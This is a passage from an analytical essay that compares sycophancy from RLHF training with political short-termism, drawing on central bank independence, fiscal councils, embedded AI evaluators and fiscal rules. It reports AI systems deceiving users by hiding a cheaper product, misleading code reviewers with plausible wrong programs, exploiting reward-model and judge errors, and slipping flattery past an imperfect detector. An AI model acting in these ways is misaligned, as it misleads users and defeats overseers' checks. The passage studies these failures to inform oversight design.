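The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that compared only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that gave far better advice.

The improvement here came from information, not time, since the typical participant finished the whole study in about five minutes. Similarly, in Healy and Lenz's experiments on voters, people stopped overweighting a president's last year once they saw total growth.

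Hindsight training left one kind of deception in place. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at 950 and 770 dollars. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the 950-dollar model did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer would have been satisfied after learning the outcome, but its real value was only 770/950, or about 0.81, because the cheaper model also met the requirement. A judge who learns only about the chosen product cannot penalise an assistant for hiding a better one. In simulations where judges learned about all three products, satisfaction matched the real value of the purchase more closely.

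The experiment is good evidence that hindsight can help when outcomes are easy to define. The assistants were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their training used no human judgments, although the simulated judge agreed with the majority of 30 people in each of ten test scenarios. A greater difficulty is that most advice can't be checked against anything as clear as the 8K requirement. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know even years later whether the answer was right.

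### Asking again after days or weeks

For advice of that kind, developers would have to ask real users later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension that does this. It prompts the user to rate a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping, then monitors their email. When a message such as a booking confirmation arrives on the same topic with similar wording, the extension prompts the user for a second rating.

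In interviews, participants gave reasons for changing their minds that an immediate rating could not have captured. One confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another followed a recipe and found it confusing. Participants also revised ratings upwards. One rated an answer as more accurate after reading several research papers.

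Later ratings have their own errors. People who know how something turned out often think they could have foreseen it, so they may mark down advice that was reasonable at the time. Surveying people can also change their answers. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how often the chatbot affirmed them.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call on AI companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for instance about regret or progress towards a goal. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on them only after checking that they measured something real.

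Their example is a person who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling the user once that the other person is probably busy may be harmless. Repeating that answer over several weeks can stop the user from facing the situation, but a rater who sees only one answer at a time would not penalise it.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to train on longer-term results. The cheapest is to reward features of an answer that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. A company could also train a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The most expensive option is to compare whole conversations by their actual results. The first two methods avoid waiting for outcomes but rely on predictions of them instead. A model under strong optimization pressure could learn to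 exploit errors in those predictions, as it can with a reward model.

### What waiting costs

How long a developer has to wait depends on how quickly the effects of advice fade. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on what a judge can miss by stopping early. Let γ be the discount factor, so that an outcome one step later counts γ times as much. After N steps, the outcomes still to come can make up at most a share

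γ^(N + 1)

of the largest possible total. Suppose each step is a day. If γ is 0.9, at most 4 per cent is still to come after 30 days. If γ is 0.99, up to 73 per cent is still to come after 30 days, and it takes about ten months to bring that below 5 per cent. By then the company may have replaced the model.

Later outcomes also have many causes besides the advice. Suppose one version of a model solves users' problems 50 per cent of the time and a better version 55 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 1,600 known outcomes for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, only 71 of 182 conversations received a second rating, and at that rate the company would need about 4,000 conversations per version.

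A company with millions of users could easily collect that many. But a single outcome gives almost no information about the quality of a single answer. If two versions had each given half the advice, learning that a user's problem was solved would raise the probability that the advice came from the better version from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent. Delayed feedback is therefore better suited to choosing between versions of a model than to grading each answer in training.

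Some harms will not show up in a user's ratings however long the company waits. The buyer of the 950-dollar dishwasher had no way of knowing about the cheaper one. Other harms fall on people who never use the model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a flattering chatbot made users less willing to repair a relationship, but the other person in the quarrel could not rate the chatbot. Good advice can also go unrewarded, because a user who heeds a warning about a medicine never experiences the harm it prevented.

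Anderson and colleagues propose adding separate constraints on harm to other people and checking whether a model flatters some groups of users more than others. Someone other than the user would have to measure both the harm and the differences in flattery.

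## Does delegating decisions to an insulated body help?

Users cannot report harms they never notice, so someone else has to look for them. Democracies have a similar problem with voters and often respond by delegating a decision or a judgment to a body that does not depend on the next vote. Central banks, for example, make decisions, while budget watchdogs only give judgments. The evidence suggests that delegation can reduce short-termism if the body has a clear goal and the government cannot easily remove its members. AI companies now use both kinds of delegate but keep the power to replace them.

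### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will not build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, the government will want to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. Economists call this time inconsistency, when the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

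Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the same argument for inflation in 1983. Suppose, as in Dubois's model, that surprise inflation raises output, here by one point for each point of surprise. The public would like output to be 2 points above normal, and its loss in any year is

loss = (2 − surprise inflation)² + inflation²

If inflation is zero and everyone expects zero, the loss is 4. But once people have agreed wages on that basis, the government can raise inflation to 1 per cent. Output rises by a point, and the loss falls to 1 + 1 = 2.

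People anticipate this. If they expect 1 per cent inflation, the government's best choice is 1.5 per cent, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. Expectations match policy only at 2 per cent. There is then no surprise and no extra output, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8, twice what it would be if the government could commit to zero inflation.

This government wants only what the public wants and has no election to win, but it still has a reason to break its promise. A government that needs votes has another reason, so delegating the decision may help with both problems.

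AI companies make promises of this kind too. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI promised to block models with a bad personality. That promise is easy to keep between launches but much harder when a popular model is ready and a competitor is about to release its own.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation

As a remedy, Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the government appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation three times the weight the public does is less tempted to create surprise inflation, and average inflation settles at about 0.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

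The drawback appears when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose that each year, after people have agreed on wages, output is equally likely to rise or fall by 2 points. A central bank can limit a fall by letting inflation rise, but a banker who strongly dislikes inflation will do less of this.

| Banker's weight on inflation | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Public's average loss |
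|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the public's | 2% | −1 | 10 |
| Three times the public's | 0.7% | −1.5 | 6.9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | −2 | 8 |

The public does best with the banker who gives inflation three times the weight the public does. If the shocks were 4 points instead of 2, the loss would be 14.4 with that banker, 16 with no delegation and 20 with a banker who cared only about inflation. Rogoff therefore recommended someone who gives inflation extra but not unlimited weight.

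Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. A government that gains from surprising the public with inflation also gains from overruling or dismissing a central banker who refuses to do so. Rogoff's remedy works only if dismissal is slow, embarrassing or otherwise harmful to the government.

### When should voters not decide?

*The Politician and the Judge* (Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, 2004) compares decisions made by the public, by politicians who face re-election, and by judges who do not. Officials in the model know which choice is best, but some do not share the public's aims.

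Suppose the popular choice is right 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of officials want what is best for the public while the rest want the opposite. A judge who follows personal conviction is right 70 per cent of the time, while a politician who badly wants to stay in office makes the popular choice, even knowing it to be wrong, and is right 60 per cent of the time. If the popular choice were right 80 per cent of the time, the public would do better to decide for itself than to rely on the judge.

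Elections work much better if voters learn how a decision turned out before they vote again, because the politician then has a reason to choose well. Maskin and Tirole concluded that the case for insulated officials is strongest when the public knows little about the best choice, information is hard to get and feedback is slow. All three conditions often hold when people rate medical or legal advice, but none hold when they rate jokes. Maskin and Tirole still thought that the most important decisions should stay with elected officials, since the public cannot remove an insulated official whose aims differ from its own.

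Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) compares a politician who wants enough votes to win with a bureaucrat who wants to look able to other professionals. They favour the bureaucrat for technical tasks that depend more on ability than on effort, or where it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has the required ability. The bureaucrat needs a standard of good performance that people can describe in advance and that is unlikely to change. For policies that take from one group and give to another, their answer depends on how precisely the public can instruct the bureaucrat.

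Judging a particular delegate requires knowing whether people agree on its goal, whether anyone can check its performance, and who appoints and dismisses it.

### Do independent central banks deliver lower inflation?

Central banks do well on the first two of these counts, since most people want low inflation and statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. In 1993, Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Growth was no less steady in countries with more independent central banks, a better result than Rogoff's model predicts.

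The comparison between countries does not prove that central bank independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that some countries have powerful groups opposed to inflation, especially in finance, and that these groups secure both low inflation and an independent central bank. If so, a country without such groups would gain little by passing a law to make its central bank independent.

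Selective reporting is a problem here, as it is in research on election budgets. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 59 studies, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found clear publication bias, though an effect of independence on inflation remained after they corrected for it.

Studying a change within one country avoids part of Posen's objection. The British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) found that the long-run inflation expectations implied by British bond prices moved with each piece of economic news before then, but hardly moved afterwards. Britain had already had an inflation target for more than four years, so the target alone does not explain the change. But Britain is only one case, and a new government had just taken office.

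Sami Alpanda and Adam Honig (2009) tested whether central bank independence affects monetary policy before elections. They found that policy loosened before elections in developing countries with weak central bank independence, but not in those with strong independence. In advanced countries they found little sign of loosening, regardless of the central bank's legal independence. Something besides the law, such as a better-informed public, may therefore restrain governments in rich countries.

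A central bank can also support pre-election spending without meaning to help anyone win. Drazen describes how this could happen in the United States. The extra spending tends to push up interest rates. A sharp rise in an election year would bring the Federal Reserve criticism, so it may supply more money to keep rates steady. Legal independence does not prevent this, because the bank is acting only to avoid criticism.

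### Pressure on the Federal Reserve

Thomas Drechsel used archival records of meetings and calls between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016 to estimate the effects of open or private pressure on the Fed. The clearest episode was Nixon's campaign to get Fed chair Arthur Burns to ease monetary policy. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7 or 8 per cent and does little for output. The estimate depends heavily on the Nixon years, when price controls and the end of fixed exchange rates also affected inflation.

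Francesco Bianchi and colleagues studied Donald Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve during his first term. Traders expected slightly lower interest rates after the tweets. This shows that they thought the pressure might work, but not that the Federal Reserve gave in to it.

In Trump's second term, the dispute turned to whether he could dismiss Federal Reserve officials. Members of the Federal Reserve's board serve 14-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Trump said he was removing one of them, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. Cook stayed in office while the case went through the courts, and the Supreme Court heard arguments in January 2026. The same month, the chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department had served subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a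 pretext for pressure over interest rates. Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower rates, then nominated Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell.

McCallum's objection fits these events well. Laws had prevented the president from setting interest rates, so the dispute shifted to who could hold the office that sets them.

### Fiscal councils judge but do not decide

Few democracies would let unelected officials set taxes and spending, because those choices create winners and losers. About fifty countries have instead set up a fiscal council, a public body that assesses the government's budgets and forecasts but cannot change them.

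Roel Beetsma and colleagues (2019) found that governments with a fiscal council made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. However, careful governments may be more likely to create a council.

In September 2022 Britain's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts of about 45 billion pounds without publishing a forecast from the country's fiscal council, the Office for Budget Responsibility. Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England bought bonds to calm the market, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. The missing forecast contributed to the turmoil, but so did the size of the tax cuts and the many pension funds that had to sell bonds as prices fell. In response, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that requires the Office to assess any major tax or spending plan, even if the government does not ask.

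In Hungary, by contrast, the government elected in 2010 removed the staff and budget of the fiscal council, which had begun work in 2009, after it criticised the government's plans. A body that can only criticise depends on others, such as investors or voters, to punish a government that ignores it.

### Expert raters and AI judges

A developer can have experts or AI models make a decision instead of ordinary raters. These delegates resemble a central bank more than a fiscal council because the developer trains directly on their preferences.

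Expert raters are well suited to questions where people agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants medical advice to be accurate, and a doctor is less likely to share a patient's mistaken beliefs. Expertise is less useful when people disagree about what a good answer is. A psychologist may know which replies tend to calm a quarrel, but not how much honesty a user should give up for calm.

Experts also need time to check answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people with programming experience a few minutes to judge computer programs. After RLHF, the model was no better at writing correct programs, but its wrong ones were harder to fault, and people accepted them about 18 percentage points more often despite their experience.

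AI judges are cheap enough to check far more answers than people can, and users cannot flatter or threaten them into giving a higher score. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. But agreement with people is a poor test of a judge, because the judge can also copy their preference for flattery. Zheng and colleagues also found that AI judges tended to prefer longer answers and whichever answer came first. A judge's instructions can also increase sycophancy, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics for supportiveness did.

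An AI judge is insulated from users, but the model it judges can learn to exploit its errors, a weakness that a central banker does not have. Developers can limit this by testing the trained model with people or with a different judge.

In every case the developer appoints the delegate and can dismiss it without telling anyone. Expert raters and AI judges can still supply knowledge that ordinary raters lack. A company that wants accurate medical advice gains from hiring doctors even though it could fire them tomorrow. But these delegates cannot hold a company to a promise, because a company under pressure to launch a popular model can give the doctors' ratings less weight.

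### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators might help if their reports make a broken promise public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Such evaluators resemble fiscal councils because they examine models and training but do not decide what a company trains or releases.

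Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within those categories.

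METR soon ran into this limit when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the conclusions themselves.

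OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company can redact confidential information and ask for a report to be delayed. The assessors have different tasks and terms, which they describe in their own announcements and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
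| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within agreed access and resources |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
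| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

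Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any extra access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see what the public does not. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

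Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

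Delayed publication deserves as much attention as redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use. But if the delay lasts past a product launch, customers will choose the model before they can read about its faults, much as voters discover a tax rise after the election.

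Evaluators meet the condition of having an agreed goal reasonably well. Apollo Research, for instance, is testing specific claims, such as that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. Such a claim is easier to disprove than a general promise that a model is safe. But none of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly about flattery or users' long-term welfare, so even good results would provide little evidence about the harms of training on immediate approval.

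The weakest point is appointment and dismissal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quoted METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and thought the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of those employees. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but examiners work for the state and have legal powers over the bank.

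METR is funded by donations, so money is less of a problem than Gyges's argument might suggest. But AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and dependence on access can still affect an evaluator. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process and how hard it contested redactions.

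The reports may still be useful. NPR reported that METR's findings on Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. A company that expelled its evaluators would also have to explain why, and Britain's experience in 2022 suggests that avoiding a watchdog can be expensive. But Britain's bond market reacted within days, and it is less clear who would punish an AI company quickly enough to change its decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in companies' decisions.

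### Who holds the delegates to account?

People who are insulated from voters can also ignore them. A central banker who keeps interest rates high may put thousands out of work, and those people cannot vote the banker out. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, took up this objection in *Unelected Power* (2018), where he argued that legislatures should delegate only where they can state a clear goal that has settled public support, and should themselves make the large choices about who gains and who loses.

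Defenders of independence reply that elected politicians can choose the goal and leave only the means to experts. The British government sets the inflation target, now 2 per cent, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why. The public can then hold the government responsible for the choice of target and the Bank for meeting it.

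That reply is weaker for AI, because the company chooses both the goal and the delegate. Users can leave for a competitor, but they have no vote on what expert raters should reward. Developers could reduce the problem by letting users decide about tone and style, where they are the best judges, and relying on experts for facts. Neither group has an obvious claim to decide when a model should comfort someone rather than contradict them.

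Evaluators who only publish reports need less public control, since nobody has to obey them. If a government gave them power to stop a release, they would need a legal mandate, and companies would need a way to appeal. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on donors, but a company that could still choose or expel them would keep much of its influence over them.

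## Do fixed rules help, and how are they evaded?

A government can limit its own choices in advance instead of handing a decision to someone else. A fiscal rule does this by setting a standing numerical limit on deficits, debt or spending. More than 100 countries had such rules by 2021, up from 20 in 1995, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures that López-Villavicencio and Oriola cite. Rules seem to reduce pre-election spending where someone enforces them, but governments often court voters in ways the rules do not cover. Similarly, if a developer penalises flattery, an AI system can still win approval in ways the penalty does not cover.

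### How a fiscal rule works

The European Union limits deficits to 3 per cent of GDP and public debt to 60 per cent. National statistical offices measure both, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks their figures. If a country exceeds a limit, the EU can open an excessive deficit procedure, which requires the government to correct the deficit and can lead to a fine if the country uses the euro. An escape clause lets the EU suspend the limits in a severe crisis, as it did from 2020 until the end of 2023.

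A weakness in any of these parts can make the others ineffective. In 2016, for example, the EU found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to correct their deficits, but set their fines at zero. An escape clause that is too easy to use makes the limit meaningless, but with no escape clause a government may have to cut spending during a recession.

American states' balanced-budget rules vary widely in strictness. In the 1990s, according to Poterba (1996), the governor had to submit a balanced budget in 44 states, and the legislature had to pass one in 37. A state could still end the year in deficit if its forecasts were wrong, and many could borrow to cover the gap. Of the 37 states, 24 also had what economists call a no-carry rule, which bans carrying a deficit into the next year. An optimistic forecast is not enough to satisfy a no-carry rule, because the rule applies to what the state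 actually collected and spent.

### Do rules make the cycle smaller?

*Do fiscal rules dampen the political business cycle?* (Rose, 2006) found that spending rose before elections and fell afterwards in American states that could carry a deficit forward, but not in states with strict no-carry rules. However, states choose their own rules, so voters who dislike debt could cause both a strict rule and a steady budget. The cycle was also about as large under governors whom term limits barred from running again, perhaps because they were spending to help their party.

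Italy offers a better comparison. The central government limited municipal budgets in 1999, then exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants in 2001. A town of 4,900 people is much like a town of 5,100, but only the larger one had to follow the rule. Bonfatti and Forni (2019) used this difference and found that towns invested more before municipal elections, and that the rule cut the increase by about two-thirds.

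Mayors' salaries also rise at 5,000 inhabitants, which might attract different candidates. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016) dealt with this by comparing towns on either side of the line before and after the 2001 exemption. The exempted towns ran larger deficits and collected less tax, and the effect was larger where the mayor could run again. This is good evidence that a rule can restrain politicians who want re-election. But the Italian state can punish a town by cutting its grants, and few national governments are subject to a higher authority with that power.

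In *Do fiscal rules constrain political budget cycles?*, Gootjes, de Haan and Jong-A-Pin (2019) studied the national budgets of 77 democracies from 1984 to 2015. They scored each country's rules from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for coverage, legal force, supporting procedures, enforcement and flexibility. The rules seemed to make no difference before the 2008 financial crisis, but after it they found budget cycles only in countries with weak rules. They suggest that governments tightened their rules after the crisis, and that the rules also began to limit budgets more often.

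This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Over the whole period, the estimated benefit of stronger rules was not statistically significant, so strong and weak rules may have worked equally well. Gootjes and colleagues also cite a study of Spanish municipalities in which a balanced-budget rule did not reduce the cycle.

Evidence from poorer countries suggests that fiscal rules restrain election-year spending. *Do Fiscal Rules Cause Fiscal Discipline Over the Electoral Cycle?* covers 67 developing countries between 1985 and 2007. Governments that are already careful may be more likely to adopt rules, so the study predicts each country's adoption from the number of its neighbours that already had them. It estimates that public consumption in election years was lower by 1.6 per cent of GDP with a rule than without one. This is probably too high, since it is about three times the usual pre-election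 rise in spending in such countries.

De Haan and colleagues found that strong rules partly offset the effect of elections in emerging and developing economies. They also cite Ebeke and Ölçer (2017), who found that an IMF lending programme cut the election-year jump in public consumption by almost two-thirds in low-income countries. The IMF can withhold the next payment of a loan, a penalty that the borrowing government cannot waive.

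Efthyvoulou (2012) is the main contrary evidence. Afonso and colleagues report that he found larger budget cycles in euro countries than in other EU members, although euro countries face stricter penalties. One possible reason is that a euro member cannot cut its own interest rates before an election, so it has only its budget to work with. Most of the years he studied came before the financial crisis, and Gootjes and colleagues also found that rules made no difference in that period, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

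A rule can also improve budgets on average without changing what happens before elections. *The EU fiscal framework and national fiscal rules* (Lehtimäki and Kraemer, 2026) concludes that the EU's rules have improved average budget balances. But a country whose deficit is normally 1 per cent of GDP can raise it to 2 per cent before every election and stay below the 3 per cent limit.

### Taxes, regulation and hidden spending

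A government that cannot spend more before an election may cut taxes instead. López-Villavicencio and Oriola tested this in 237 regions of 25 EU countries, using a European Commission index of how strong each country's fiscal rules were. The table shows how growth per person changed in national election years.

| Strength of fiscal rules | Public spending | Income and wealth tax receipts |
|---|---|---|
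| Slightly below average | +1.0 points | No significant change |
| Strongest in the data | −0.7 points | −3.8 points |

In election years under the strongest rules, spending grew more slowly than usual, but tax receipts grew much more slowly. López-Villavicencio and Oriola concluded that strict rules lead governments to switch from spending to tax cuts. They refer to changes in the "tax rate", but they measured receipts, which can also fall for other reasons.

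The result also changed in a later version of the paper, where López-Villavicencio and Oriola report that strong rules prevent right-wing governments from cutting taxes before elections and are less binding on left-wing ones. The switch to tax cuts is therefore plausible but not well established.

Politicians can also turn to policies outside the budget. Johnson, Mitchell and Yamarik studied American states where one party held both the legislature and the governorship. Six of ten fiscal policies depended significantly on which party was in power, but only two of ten did in states with no-carry rules. Regulation in those states tended to be more partisan, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2011). The study concerns partisan policies rather than attempts to win votes before an election, but a researcher who looked only at budgets would have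 thought the rule had made the parties more alike.

Creative accounting lets a government obey a rule on paper. One way to look for it is to compare the deficit with the growth of debt:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

If a government reports a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP and its debt rises by 5 per cent of GDP, the adjustment is the remaining 2 per cent. Many adjustments are legitimate. A government that borrows to buy shares adds to its debt but not to its deficit, because it owns the shares in return. But a government can also record a subsidy to a failing state company as a purchase of shares, which keeps the cost out of the deficit.

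Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014) found that EU governments used such devices more around elections, especially where budgets were less transparent. Reischmann (2016) also found an electoral pattern in OECD countries' adjustments. Studies that use only the official deficit may therefore overstate how well fiscal rules work.

The same doubt applies to the American evidence. In *The Elusive Costs and the Immaterial Gains of Fiscal Constraints*, Canova and Pappa found that the economies of 48 states behaved similarly whatever their fiscal constraints, and attributed this to creative accounting. They did not study elections, but if they are right, some no-carry states may have moved election spending out of the official budget.

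### Before, during and after a ban

A ban in Colombia shows how officials respond to a rule that applies only at certain times. From four months before the first round of each presidential election until the second round, public bodies may not use direct contracting, in which they choose a supplier without competition. In 2026 the ban ran from 31 January to 21 June. Health, defence and emergencies are exempt, and officials can still use competitive procedures.

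*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) compares the number of contracts signed each week in four presidential election years with the same weeks in ten other years. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| | Last two weeks before the ban | During the ban | After the second round | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts | +209%* | −95%* | +6% | −26% |
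| Small purchases | +18% | +18%* | −9% | +6% |

Direct contracts tripled just before the ban, almost stopped during it and then returned to normal. Over the whole period they fell by 26 per cent, but with only four elections to study, that could be chance. The ban may have changed little except when officials signed contracts. Some of the early rush was probably sensible planning, since an office that needs a cleaner until June has to hire one in January.

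Some business also moved into small purchases, a quick procedure with a five-day invitation in which the lowest price wins. Only contracts below a certain value qualify, and officials were already adjusting their estimates to get under the limit. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño calculate that 86 per cent of the contracts valued up to 5 per cent below the limit were there because of it. This clustering was somewhat stronger during the ban. In Chile, similar clustering disappeared after the government abolished one such limit, which is good evidence that the limits cause the clustering.

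Contracts can also grow after officials have chosen a procedure. A Colombian public body must hold a full open tender for contracts above a certain value, but the law allows it to enlarge a contract by up to half after awarding it. Of the contracts that officials had kept just below the tender limit, 46 per cent ended up above it.

The study is better evidence of how people get around a rule than of why they do it. It does not prove that officials were seeking votes. Colombian mayors cannot run for immediate re-election, and the closeness of the last mayoral election did not predict how much a town's contracts clustered below the small-purchase limit.

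### A limit on agreement

AI developers could limit flattery with a numerical rule of their own. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty that stops training from making a model agree with false claims more often than it did before.

As before, let k be the optimization pressure, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average values of exp(k × score) for answers that agree with a false claim and answers that correct it. Training makes agreement more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. Now subtract a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer. Each one's weight shrinks by the same factor, exp(−kλ), so their average weight becomes m₁ × exp(−kλ). Agreement stays at its starting level if this equals m₀, which gives

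λ = (1/k) × log(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, training will not increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scored 0.5 and every correction scored 0. Then m₁ is exp(0.5k) and m₀ is 1, so the penalty λ is 0.5 at any level of pressure, which exactly cancels the reward model's bias. At k = 4, the model would still agree 30 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent without the penalty.

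When agreeing answers vary in score, the right penalty depends on the pressure, k. In the example with crude flattery, nine in ten agreeing answers scored 0.41 and the rest scored −4.6. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at k = 1 and 0.38 at k = 4. A developer who raised k from 1 to 4 but kept the penalty at 0.30 would let agreement rise.

This is the smallest change that meets the limit, as measured by KL divergence from the ordinary trained model. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it does not change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections. It only returns the model's rate of agreement to its starting level.

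But the starting level of sycophancy may already be too high. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models came from earlier stages of training, and this penalty would leave that sycophancy in place. A fiscal rule can similarly stop a deficit from growing without requiring the government to reduce it.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would also take a lot of computation, and the results might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty that limits the average rate of agreement. Suppose the reward model scores agreement one point higher on half of all questions and has no bias on the rest. If the model being trained initially agrees 30 per cent of the time and k is 1, a penalty of 0.55 keeps the average at 30 per cent. But agreement rises to 40 per cent on the first half of the questions and falls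 to 20 per cent on the second.

### When the detector misses something

The penalty works only if a program can detect during training when an answer agrees with a user's false claim. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, training a small classifier, or checking the model's internal activity. All three methods will make mistakes, because an answer can support a false belief without stating it, for example by mentioning only the facts that fit.

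Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers. The missed answers keep their full score of 0.5, while the penalty lowers the others to 0.

| | Before training | After training at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the detector finds | 27% | 22.7% |
| Agreement that the detector misses | 3% | 18.6% |
| All agreement | 30% | 41.3% |

A developer who relied on the detector would see agreement fall from 27 to 23 per cent when it had risen from 30 to 41. The penalty still helps, since agreement would have reached 76 per cent without it. At k = 1, total agreement would rise only to 31 per cent, so a detector that is good enough for light training can be poor for heavy training.

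When training penalizes an AI system for agreeing with users, forms of agreement that the penalty misses become more common because they now score higher than any other answer. Creative accounting similarly lowers the official deficit without improving the public finances.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that selecting the highest-scoring of several answers then produced less sycophancy. Nobody has yet shown that the smallest penalty keeps more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

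### Written principles as rules

Developers also write principles for how their models should behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

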